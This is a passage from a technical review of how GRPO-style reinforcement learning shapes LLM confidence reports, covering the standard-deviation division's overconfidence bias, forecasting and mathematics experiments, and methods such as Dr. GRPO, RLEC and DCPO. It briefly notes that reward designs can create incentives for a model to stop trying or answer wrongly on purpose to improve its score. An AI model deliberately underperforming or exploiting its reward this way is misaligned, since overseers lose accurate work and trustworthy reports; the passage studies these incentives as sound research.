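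The calculation assumes a large group, a small spread and a negligible ε. In a large group, one response hardly affects the standard deviation that divides its own advantage. Bereket and Leskovec also assume a large group, and they ignore the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation. With a small spread, the scoring rule is close to a straight line over the range of the reports. A wider spread weakens the pull toward overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The simulated reports concentrated around 0.7 had a standard deviation of about 0.15. Calculating σ₁ and σ₀ for that distribution under the Brier score gives a target of about 0.79, compared with 0.82 from the narrow-cluster formula at the same mean.

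The drift has the same direction in small groups as in large ones. If the rule is a straight line over the group's reports, a response's advantage after division is the number of standard deviations by which its report exceeds the group's average, with the sign reversed if the event doesn't happen. On average, this is 2p − 1 times that number for any group size. The linear score, the improper rule from the first section, would produce the same advantages. So in a tight group, the division turns every smooth, strictly proper rule into one whose best report is certainty.

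The constant ε matters only when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. If σ₁ and σ₀ are both far smaller than ε, both outcomes get a weight of about 1/ε, so the target returns to p and the division changes only the step size. But ε is typically tiny, such as 10⁻⁶. Suppose 15 of 16 responses report 0.70 and the last reports 0.71. The standard deviation of their Brier rewards is about 0.0014 if the event happens and 0.0034 if it doesn't, which is still more than a thousand times ε. If all 16 agree exactly, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. ε therefore does almost nothing to prevent overconfidence in a model that reports whole percentages.

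### What happened in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a task with known probabilities. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and drew each category's true rate of "yes" at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers that set, for each category, the chance of reporting each of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward was the log score.

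With the division, the model learned to report 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for every category above it, as the calculation predicts. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both models put the likelier answer above 50% and were right about 75.1% of the time, so always reporting 99% confidence in that answer gives an error of 0.239. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 because a category with a rate of 0.55 got the same report as one with a rate of 0.95.

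The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and data from a large laboratory screen. The screen used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time, and measured the effects. The model read the name of a gene and a list of 15 other genes that characterise some aspect of the cell's state. It gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the first gene would strongly affect that state. Half of the examples had strong effects, and the test genes were not in the training data. Each group had four responses, and the reward was again the log score.

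| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Original GRPO's ECE of 0.292 is close to the 0.32 that a model would have if it always claimed 99% confidence at an accuracy of 67%. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same training step as the other models, although its reward on the validation questions had started to fall early in the run. Stopping earlier would have given a better model, so 0.292 reflects the result of continued training rather than the best that original GRPO can do.

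Clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the model, did not cause the overconfidence. In the synthetic task, the expected calibration error with the division was 0.239 whether training used no clipping, a normal limit or a limit 200 times tighter. Without the division, the error never exceeded 0.005. In the CRISPR experiment, all four algorithms used clipping, but only one was badly calibrated.

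A few months earlier, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had seen signs of the problem in real forecasting. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the Brier score and groups of four. When they divided by the standard deviation, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. These shares alone don't show which model was better calibrated, because many questions on a prediction market have a nearly certain answer. But the model trained with the division also gave a probability of 1 while writing that it might be missing something. The paper gives the same explanation as this section, that the division removes the asymmetry between frequent small gains and rare large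 losses.

### Events with more than two outcomes

Elections and sports tournaments have many possible outcomes, and for these the distortion is less predictable. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to any number of outcomes. Their Proposition 2 considers responses that all rely on the same evidence. Let q(k) now be the true probability of outcome k given that evidence, and σₖ the standard deviation of the scores that the model's reports would get if k happened. As groups become large, the target of the divided update becomes

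q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σₖ + ε)] ÷ [sum of q(j)/(σⱼ + ε) over all outcomes j]

The target equals the true distribution only if all the σₖ are equal. If the more likely outcomes have the smaller σₖ, the target is at least as concentrated as the true distribution, and usually more so, which makes the model overconfident. Otherwise the target can be flatter than the true distribution, or move probability from one outcome to another. Even with two outcomes, the target can be too cautious. When reports cluster around 0.3 for an event with a probability of 0.7, the target is 0.5, although it doesn't stay at that value.

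With three outcomes, the caution can last. Suppose A, B and C have true probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the model's reports are correct on average. Every response gives C exactly 0.4, so the responses differ only in how they split the remaining 0.6 between A and B, typically by one percentage point. The table shows what happens to a response that moves one point from B to A.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in Brier reward | Change after division |
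|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +0.016 | +1 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.024 | −1 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.004 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.2 |

Without the division, the changes average out to zero, so the update leaves the honest forecast unchanged. If C happens, the Brier score penalises a more uneven split between A and B very slightly more. The division makes this difference count as much as the differences when A or B happens. The update then moves probability from A to B until both have 0.3, although A is twice as likely as B. Ye and colleagues' formula gives this group a target of about 0.19 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.75 for C. The responses can't move towards 0.75 on C because they all give C the same probability.

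So we can't tell from theory alone which way a model will err when events have many outcomes. Ye and colleagues ran the comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched a news archive, read some of the articles and gave a probability for each possible outcome of a Polymarket event. Ye and colleagues trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division, using groups of 16 and an ε of 10⁻⁶. They tested it on 230 later events, which had about eight possible outcomes on average. Each run produced 3,188 forecasts at various dates before the events were settled.

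| Training reward | Division | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The Brier penalty here adds up the squared gaps for all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the log score and the division therefore made the model's forecasts worse, and slightly worse than uniform guessing.

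Part of the gap between the two runs trained with the Brier score comes from invalid forecasts. Each got the maximum penalty of 2, and 121 of them add almost 0.08 to the average. Leaving them out reduces the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. The two log-score runs had similar numbers of invalid forecasts, so their gap of 0.09 is cleaner evidence.

When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, the outcome rated most likely was correct about equally often, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p-values of 0.099 and 0.114). The division mainly harmed calibration, and the models trained with it gave more concentrated forecasts. The distortion was therefore overconfidence here too, although the formula allows other distortions.

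The proposition doesn't describe these runs exactly, because it assumes that all responses in a group have the same evidence, and here each response did its own searches. The paper's confidence intervals cover only the variation between test questions, and another training run could give somewhat different numbers. Still, the effect appeared under two scoring rules, in the same direction as in the experiments on events with two outcomes.

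### Leaving out the division

The remedy predates the diagnosis. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division from GRPO in March 2025 and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They were training models on mathematics, with a reward only for correct answers, and calibration was not their concern. They objected that the division gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, because the rewards for those questions vary little. (Dr. GRPO also removes a separate division, by the length of the response, which had encouraged long wrong answers.)

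That bias is milder than the one in forecasting. If a model solves a question with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the question's weight by 2 at p = 0.5 and by about 10 at p = 0.01. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, training with the division maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p. Both are highest when the model solves every question, so the division only changes how much weight each question gets during training. In forecasting with a shared outcome, the division changes the weights of the two outcomes of the same question, which changes the forecast that training leads to.

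Several groups that train forecasters now leave out the division by the standard deviation. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with the Brier score, a mean-centred update and groups of eight. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the same model with five strictly proper rules and no division, to keep each rule's rewards on their original scale. All five rules lowered the ECE, from 0.110 before training to between 0.043 and 0.095. Neither project trained a version with the division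 for comparison, so their results show that the mean-centred update works but not how much leaving out the division helped.

In their study of the five rules, Turtel and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, reasoning that it too changes what the model is rewarded for. This seems to matter much less than dropping the division, since Bereket and Leskovec's CRISPR runs without the division were well calibrated even with a small penalty.

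Outside event forecasting, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express uncertainty that matches their internal uncertainty. Dropping the division by the standard deviation improved its main measure by 0.06 on average for Llama-3.1-8B. The analysis above may not apply to such tasks, because the responses in a group may each receive a separate grade.

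### What the division was good for

The division does have a use, and the best evidence for it comes from mathematics. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that it acts as an adaptive step size. The gradient for a question can change quickly when its rewards vary a lot, so a smaller step is safer there, while a larger step is safe when the rewards vary little. For a simplified model with rewards of 0 or 1, they prove a better bound on convergence speed with the division than without it.

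In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, the version with the division led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones midway through training, but the gap later narrowed. There was no clear difference with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found no benefit in short runs with a one-billion-parameter model. The version without either division reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO.

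Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies all differences between rewards, including noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when another model had scored the responses and many of the scores were noisy and similar, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. An event's outcome is a noisy signal of its probability, so forecasting probably benefits less from the division than mathematics does.

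Removing the division by the standard deviation can do more harm when training combines several rewards. The *GDPO* (2026) paper tests GDPO, an alternative to GRPO that normalizes each reward separately, on small models learning to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With standard GRPO, 76% of the outputs had the right format. Without the division, none did, although accuracy fell by only about one point.

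In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study, the Polymarket model became less extreme without division by the standard deviation, but some of its responses switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. They reduced the problem by adding penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. Later evidence suggests that models can follow the required format without the division. With penalties for a bad format but no division, the GLM-4.5-Air runs produced only 3 and 13 invalid forecasts out of 3,188, while the run with the division and the Brier score produced 121.

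Without the division, the size of the rewards directly affects the stability of training. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggested that the Brier score's limited range makes the updates less noisy. One possible compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions. One event's outcome hardly changes this standard deviation, so the event's two possible outcomes would get nearly equal weights and the target would stay close to the true probability. Ge and colleagues tested this version in their mathematics experiments. On a harder training set, it did better than no division and worse than dividing within each group. Neither Bereket and Leskovec nor Ye and colleagues tested it, so its effect on calibration is still an open question.

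## What does the division do when each response has its own grade?

In question answering, each response in a group gives its own answer and is graded separately. One group can therefore contain both correct and wrong answers, which is impossible when every response forecasts the same event. In very large groups, separate grades remove the shared-outcome bias, provided the model can tell how hard each question is. In groups of the size researchers use, much of the bias can remain.

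### Very large groups

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, whatever confidence it reports. In a group of thousands of responses, a share of almost exactly p is correct, so the group's mean reward μ and standard deviation σ come out nearly the same every time. For a response that reports q, the average advantage after division is

(expected reward for reporting q − μ) / σ

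Since μ and σ are nearly constant, this is highest where the expected reward is highest, at q = p. Dividing by σ changes how far the update moves the model on this question, but not which report it favours. When all responses forecast the same event, larger groups don't help in this way, because σ depends on the outcome.

However, the argument covers one question at a time, and σ differs between questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the model always gets them right, while the other half are uncertain and it gets each one right 50% of the time. The model can't distinguish the two kinds, and it reports 0.9 and 0.6 equally often on both. Its honest report is 0.75. On the easy questions only the confidences differ, so σ is 0.075 under the combined reward. On the uncertain questions σ is about 0.77. Dividing by σ therefore gives the easy questions about ten times as much weight,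 and the best common report rises to about 0.96. Forecasting a single event is the extreme case, since the model can't know the outcome beforehand.

### Small groups

When a group has only a few responses, the individual grades change the standard deviation even if the model's estimate of the question's difficulty is exact. The following argument is derived from the reward and the update formula, not from an experiment. We can compare the group of four from the first section, which has one right and one wrong answer at each of the confidences 0.9 and 0.6, with a group that has the same confidences but four right answers.

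| | All four correct | One wrong at each confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting 0.9 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, −0.81 |
| Rewards for reporting 0.6 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.84, −0.36 |
| Standard deviation | 0.075 | 0.77 |
| Average advantage of 0.9, mean-centred | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Average advantage of 0.9, after division | +1 | −0.10 |

Without the division, the two groups push confidence in opposite directions with equal force. With it, the all-correct group pushes confidence up about ten times as hard as the mixed group pushes it down. In the mixed group, most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between right and wrong answers, which dwarfs the differences due to confidence. In the all-correct group, confidence is the only thing that differs, so the division scales it up to full size. (Under a reward for correctness alone, such a group has no effect at all, because its rewards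 are equal.)

The imbalance grows as the model's reports get closer together. If the reports are 0.8 and 0.7 instead, the preference in the mixed group shrinks to about 0.03, but the advantages in the all-correct group are still +1 and −1.

A group in which every answer is wrong pushes confidence down just as strongly. To find the net effect, we average over all possible combinations of grades. The next table shows the result for groups in which half the responses report 0.9 and half report 0.6. We assume that the grades are independent, that answers are equally likely to be correct at either confidence, and that the constant ε is negligible. Without the division, the threshold for favouring 0.9 is 0.75, as before.

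| Responses per group | With the division, the update favours 0.9 when p is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.63 |
| Very large | 0.75 |

With eight responses, a model that is right 70% of the time therefore learns to report 0.9 rather than 0.6, although 0.6 is closer to the truth. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, it can instead learn to report too little confidence. In groups of two, the division favours 0.4 over 0.1 only when p is above 0.5, while the scoring rule alone favours 0.4 whenever p is above 0.25.

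All-correct groups are common on easy questions. If p = 0.9 and each group has eight responses, 43% of groups (0.9⁸) are all correct. Suppose half of the responses report 0.9, the honest figure, and half report 1. In an all-correct group their rewards differ by only 0.01, but the division turns this into an advantage of −1 for reporting 0.9 and +1 for reporting 1. Across the other groups, the advantages for reporting 1 nearly cancel out. On average, reporting 1 gets an advantage of about +0.43, although its expected reward is 0.01 lower than that of the honest report.

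Larger groups reduce the problem, since the share of all-correct groups at p = 0.9 falls to 19% with 16 responses and to 3% with 32. But many training questions are easier than that, or too hard for the model to answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled 50 responses to each training question and computed a target confidence for each response. 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, which requires all 50 answers to a question to be right or all to be wrong. High confidence is correct on a question that the model never fails, but the strong push toward high confidence on such questions also raises confidence on harder ones that look the same to the model.

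### What experiments show

*EmoCaliber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of the division with separate grades, using a model that names the emotion an image conveys. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, to reason in fixed steps and state a confidence. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 further examples. The reward gave one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, and applied either the Brier or the log penalty to the stated confidence. They tested each penalty with and without the division. The table gives emotion recognition results for test images from the same sources as the training data.

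| Penalty in training | Division | Accuracy | Brier penalty on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 54.1% | 0.239 |
| Brier | yes | 53.9% | 0.451 |
| Brier | no | 54.5% | 0.428 |
| Log | yes | 53.7% | 0.446 |
| Log | no | 55.0% | 0.228 |

At 54% accuracy, a model that always claimed certainty would have a Brier penalty of 0.46. Three of the four runs came close to this, although they started from a reasonably calibrated model. Removing the division prevented the damage under the log penalty but made little difference under the Brier penalty, so the division can't be the only cause. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Brier penalty constrains confidence too weakly. They also describe training on this task as unstable, with small changes in the set-up leading to very different results, so a single run of each version is weak evidence.

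Their explanation, which matches the derivation above, is that the division magnifies small differences when the rewards in a group are close together. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the same reason for training with a mean-centred update. But neither work isolates the division's effect on all-correct groups, because removing the division changes every group. A cleaner test would keep the division for groups with mixed grades and drop it for the rest.

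RLCR leaves out the division, so its good calibration doesn't show that the division is harmless here. In Appendix B.2 of their paper, Damani and colleagues explain that they followed Turtel and colleagues in removing it because this might help the model learn from examples on which it is extremely miscalibrated. They also averaged the loss over the total number of tokens in the local batch and added a reward for the required format, but neither change rescales a group by the spread of its own rewards. They did not train a version with the division, so their results don't show how much removing it helped either. With 32 responses per question, the small-group effect might have been modest on all but the easiest questions.

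*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, however, reports that RLCR training with the combined reward cut Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14. The paper's formula for the advantage includes the division. If the runs followed that formula, the division didn't stop calibration from improving. It could still account for some of the remaining error, but the main comparison doesn't test this because it varies the training method and the starting model, not the division.

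### When the user sets the required confidence

The division can also erase a penalty's size altogether. This happened in a method that lets the user choose how sure the model must be before it answers. The user writes a confidence target t into the prompt, and the model either answers or declines. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a question with chance of success p, the expected reward for answering is

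p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t, so a model that maximises its reward answers only when it is sure enough.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* calls this method Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) and reports that it failed. The researchers drew a random target for each training example and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. The model declined to answer about as often whatever the target was, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where guessing carries no penalty. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning one strategy for so many targets, and had the model state its confidence instead.

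He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure largely to the division. All responses in a group have the same prompt and so the same target. If only two different rewards occur in the group, and a share ρ of the responses gets the higher one, the advantages after division are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower one.

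The rewards themselves have dropped out. In a group of eight with six refusals and two wrong answers, for example, the target has no effect on the update:

| Target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Its mean-centred advantage | Its advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.08 | −1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

With two responses, one an answer and one a refusal, the answer gets an advantage of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The update then favours answering whenever p is above one half, even if the user has asked for 90%.

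A group's advantages can reflect the size of the penalty only if the group contains correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. When He and colleagues reproduced ERT with eight responses per question, such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not make the method work. On mathematics, more groups then contained all three outcomes, but the model's refusal rates for different targets still largely overlapped. This may be because the division weakens the penalty's effect even in these groups. With three correct answers, one wrong answer and four refusals, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the penalty 81 times as large, but the wrong answer's advantage only goes from −0.95 to −2.62.

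Their own method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), uses a mean-centred update, which keeps the full size of the penalty. That penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so prompts with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a given target by (1 − t)ᵇ. This factor is positive and the same for the whole group, so answering still has a positive expected reward exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.9, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −9 when b = 0, compared with 0.1 and −0.9 when b = 1. During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1, so that the model gets a strong signal about the targets early on and more stable updates later.

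He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from the modified HotpotQA, with targets up to 0.9. They tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target had little effect on models trained with ERT, with a fixed penalty, or for correctness alone.

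When He and colleagues put the division back into RLEC, the refusal rates for different targets nearly coincided again. This is good evidence that the division hides the target from the model. But removing the division was not enough, because the refusal rates still failed to separate during training when b was fixed at 1. With b fixed at 0 they separated early but fluctuated sharply, and at 0.5 they separated only after about 400 steps. The case for the gradual schedule is less clear, since fixing b at 0.5 gave slightly better calibration at the end of training but slightly lower accuracy when the model had to answer everything. The researchers trained each version only once, so such small differences may be due to chance.

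The model adjusts to the accuracy target but does not always reach it. Its 81% accuracy was below the 90% the user asked for. The gap was widest on obscure facts, averaging 38 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. Control was finer on competition mathematics, where the refusal rate rose fairly smoothly over targets spaced 0.01 apart and kept rising up to a target of 0.95, beyond the range used in training.

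He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, training both without the division. They kept an RLCR answer only if its stated confidence reached the target. For a target t, they gave each correct answer 1 − t points, each wrong answer −t and each refusal 0, then averaged over targets and questions. The 4-billion-parameter models scored 0.214 with RLEC and 0.235 with RLCR, while the 30-billion-parameter models scored 0.261 with RLEC and 0.236 with RLCR. A model can therefore learn to act on a target directly about as well as it learns to state a confidence for someone else to compare with the target.

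Leaving out the division lowered accuracy only slightly when He and colleagues trained the smaller model for correctness alone. The model got 58.5% of test questions right with the division and 58.2% without it. But *Learning to Correct* (2026), which trains models to use several attempts at a problem, found that keeping the division made learning more sample-efficient on mazes for all three methods tested.

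## Should one reward train both the answer and the confidence?

GRPO computes one advantage for each response and applies it to every token in the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. Under the combined reward, a sensibly low confidence on a wrong answer usually becomes less likely, because it shares the answer's negative advantage. The reasoning also becomes more or less likely depending on which confidence was sampled after it.

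Suppose a group has two right answers, both with confidence 0.9, and two wrong answers, with confidences 0.9 and 0.1. The table splits each answer's mean-centred advantage into the parts that come from correctness and from the Brier penalty.

| Response | Correctness part | Brier part | Shared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.9 (two responses) | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| Wrong, 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.10 |
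| Wrong, 0.1 | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.30 |

The report of 0.1 was a good forecast. The Brier part of the reward alone would make that report more likely, but the shared advantage makes it less likely. The two wrong answers are equally wrong, but the reasoning behind one gets an advantage almost four times as negative as the reasoning behind the other.

The correctness part of a shared reward adds noise to the training of the confidence tokens, but no bias. Once the model has written an answer, the correctness part is the same whatever confidence follows, so over many samples it cancels out, as a constant baseline does, and only the Brier part remains. For the reasoning tokens, the Brier part does not cancel out, because some reasoning leads to better forecasts. For example, a model that checks its answer can state a more extreme confidence and score better. Applying the two parts to separate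 tokens removes the noise, this incentive for reasoning that improves forecasts, and any incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the training signal for the reasoning noisier. In the all-correct group from the previous section, the division gave the report of 0.9 an advantage of +1 and the report of 0.6 an advantage of −1. If every token in a response shares its advantage, sound reasoning followed by a report of 0.6 also gets the full −1, so training makes that reasoning less likely only because of the reported confidence.

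### Training only the confidence

The simplest way to separate the two is to leave the answer out of the update. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer a question first. It then treats the answer as part of the prompt, has the model write a confidence from 0 to 10, and trains it only on the confidence tokens. The reward is the log score, with confidences of 0 and 10 moved slightly inwards so that the penalty stays finite. Adding a log penalty to the reward for correctness can teach a model to stop trying, as the earlier section on deliberate errors showed. That incentive is absent here because the model can't improve its score by changing the answer.

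Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Before training, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, but its ECE was 0.35 and its AUROC only 0.59. They report that training substantially improved calibration and that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data.

The method uses a proper scoring rule cleanly, but it doesn't teach the model to answer better. Tan and colleagues class it with methods that treat accuracy as secondary. The separation between answer and confidence is also incomplete, since the same weights produce both. Training on the confidence tokens can therefore change later answers, though those changes aren't rewarded.

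### Separate rewards in one training run

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains the answer and the confidence at once with DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on correctness, and those after it get one based only on the quality of the confidence. Each advantage is computed with its own group mean and standard deviation.

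One comparison of DCPO and RLCR trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with eight responses per question and tested it on five sets of competition problems. Before this training, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.435 across the five sets. DCPO reduced it to 0.128, and RLCR, which trains every token with the combined reward, reduced it to 0.139. DCPO's accuracy was 60.8%, 4.3 percentage points above RLCR's. With Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, RLCR was also less accurate than both DCPO and correctness-only training.

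RLCR's accuracy loss depends on how the model trained for correctness alone is tested. That model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to give a confidence, a request absent from its training prompts. RLCR's 56.5% is 3.9 points below the first figure and 0.9 below the second. A fairer control would be a model trained for correctness with the confidence request in its prompts. DCPO and RLCR were both trained with that request, so the mismatch between training and test prompts doesn't affect the 4.3-point gap between them.

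Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, later reran the comparison on seven mathematics sets. They allowed longer responses and trained three models per method at the largest size. The table compares their results with those of Ma and colleagues, with accuracy listed before ECE.

| Experiment | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
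| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 66.0%, 0.221 | 66.3%, 0.186 | 65.1%, 0.220 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0%, 0.391 | 49.4%, 0.145 | 50.1%, 0.203 |

DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR at 8 billion parameters, by 4.0 points, but the difference was close to zero at 1.7 billion and slightly negative at 4 billion. RLCR had the lower ECE at every size, so DCPO's earlier advantage in calibration did not reappear. At 8 billion parameters, DCPO calibrated the model no better than training for correctness alone did. The evidence therefore supports using separate rewards to protect accuracy in larger models, but it does not support DCPO's particular reward for confidence.

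Both papers define GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues left out of the original RLCR. If the RLCR runs in these comparisons included this division, some of their accuracy loss may come from the noise it adds to the reasoning tokens. Neither paper tests this.

DCPO also divides its confidence rewards by their standard deviation, so the small-group bias from the previous section remains, though it should be weaker. In the group with one right and one wrong answer at each of the confidence levels 0.9 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.77 under the combined reward but 0.30 under the Brier penalty alone, which leaves out the point for correctness. An all-correct group would push confidence up about four times as hard as this mixed group pushes it down, compared with ten times under the combined reward.

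### Does better calibration conflict with accuracy?

Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's accuracy loss to a fundamental conflict between accuracy and calibration, but their proof omits a term that reverses the result. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the direction that improves its calibration also lowers its accuracy. If they were right, no single reward could serve both aims well.

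The proof considers a model's responses to a single question. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence of a response. Let r be the average of R, which is the model's accuracy, and let c be the average of φ. The model is overconfident if c is above r. The calibration loss penalises the distance between c and r, for example by (c − r)². The proof assumes that right answers tend to have higher confidence, so the covariance Cov(R, φ) is positive.

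Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative. Ma and colleagues use the Fisher metric, which compares gradients by how they change the probabilities of responses instead of how they change the parameters. If the model can adjust those probabilities freely, the inner product of the gradients of r and c is simply Cov(R, φ). Raising accuracy therefore also raises average confidence. An overconfident model needs lower confidence, so the two aims seem to pull in opposite directions. With the squared loss, the proof's inner product is

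−2(c − r)·Cov(R, φ)

which is negative.

But the loss depends on r as well as c, and r changes when the model does. Appendix A.2 of the paper defines the loss using the model's current accuracy, then differentiates it only through c, as if the accuracy were a fixed number. Differentiating through both gives

2(c − r)·[Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

The covariance equals Var(R) times the difference between the average confidence of right answers and that of wrong ones. This difference is at most 1, and equals 1 only if every right answer has confidence 1 and every wrong one has confidence 0, in which case the model isn't overconfident. The inner product is therefore positive for an overconfident model that sometimes gets the question right. Becoming more accurate raises r by more than it raises c, which narrows the gap between them.

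Suppose a model is right half the time and reports an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Then c is 0.9, Var(R) is 0.25 and Cov(R, φ) is 0.025. The paper's formula gives −0.02, and the full derivative gives +0.18.

RLCR's Brier penalty applies to each response separately, not to the averages, so neither formula describes it exactly, but the same method works. For a model that reports the same confidence q every time, the inner product between accuracy and the Brier reward is (2q − 1)·Var(R), so the two aims agree when q is above one half and conflict when it is below. RLCR also gives a point for a correct answer, which adds Var(R) and brings the total to 2q·Var(R). A small step on the combined reward therefore never lowers accuracy in this idealised setting. For an overconfident model that reports 0.9, the combined reward pushes towards right answers 1.8 times as hard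 as the reward for correctness alone.

This calculation suggests another explanation for the lost accuracy. At any confidence q, the combined reward is 2q higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Once the model has learned to report 0.1 on a hard question, being right adds only 0.2 points. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the reward by 0.15 points, nearly as much. Since every token shares the advantage, chance variation in confidence can then obscure which reasoning works.

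RLCR lost the most accuracy on hard problems, which fits this explanation. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, it scored 90.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems, compared with 88.0% for correctness-only training under the same test prompt. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for correctness-only training. Fan and colleagues found that RLCR lost less than one percentage point on MATH-500 and about seven on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the AIME gaps are uncertain.

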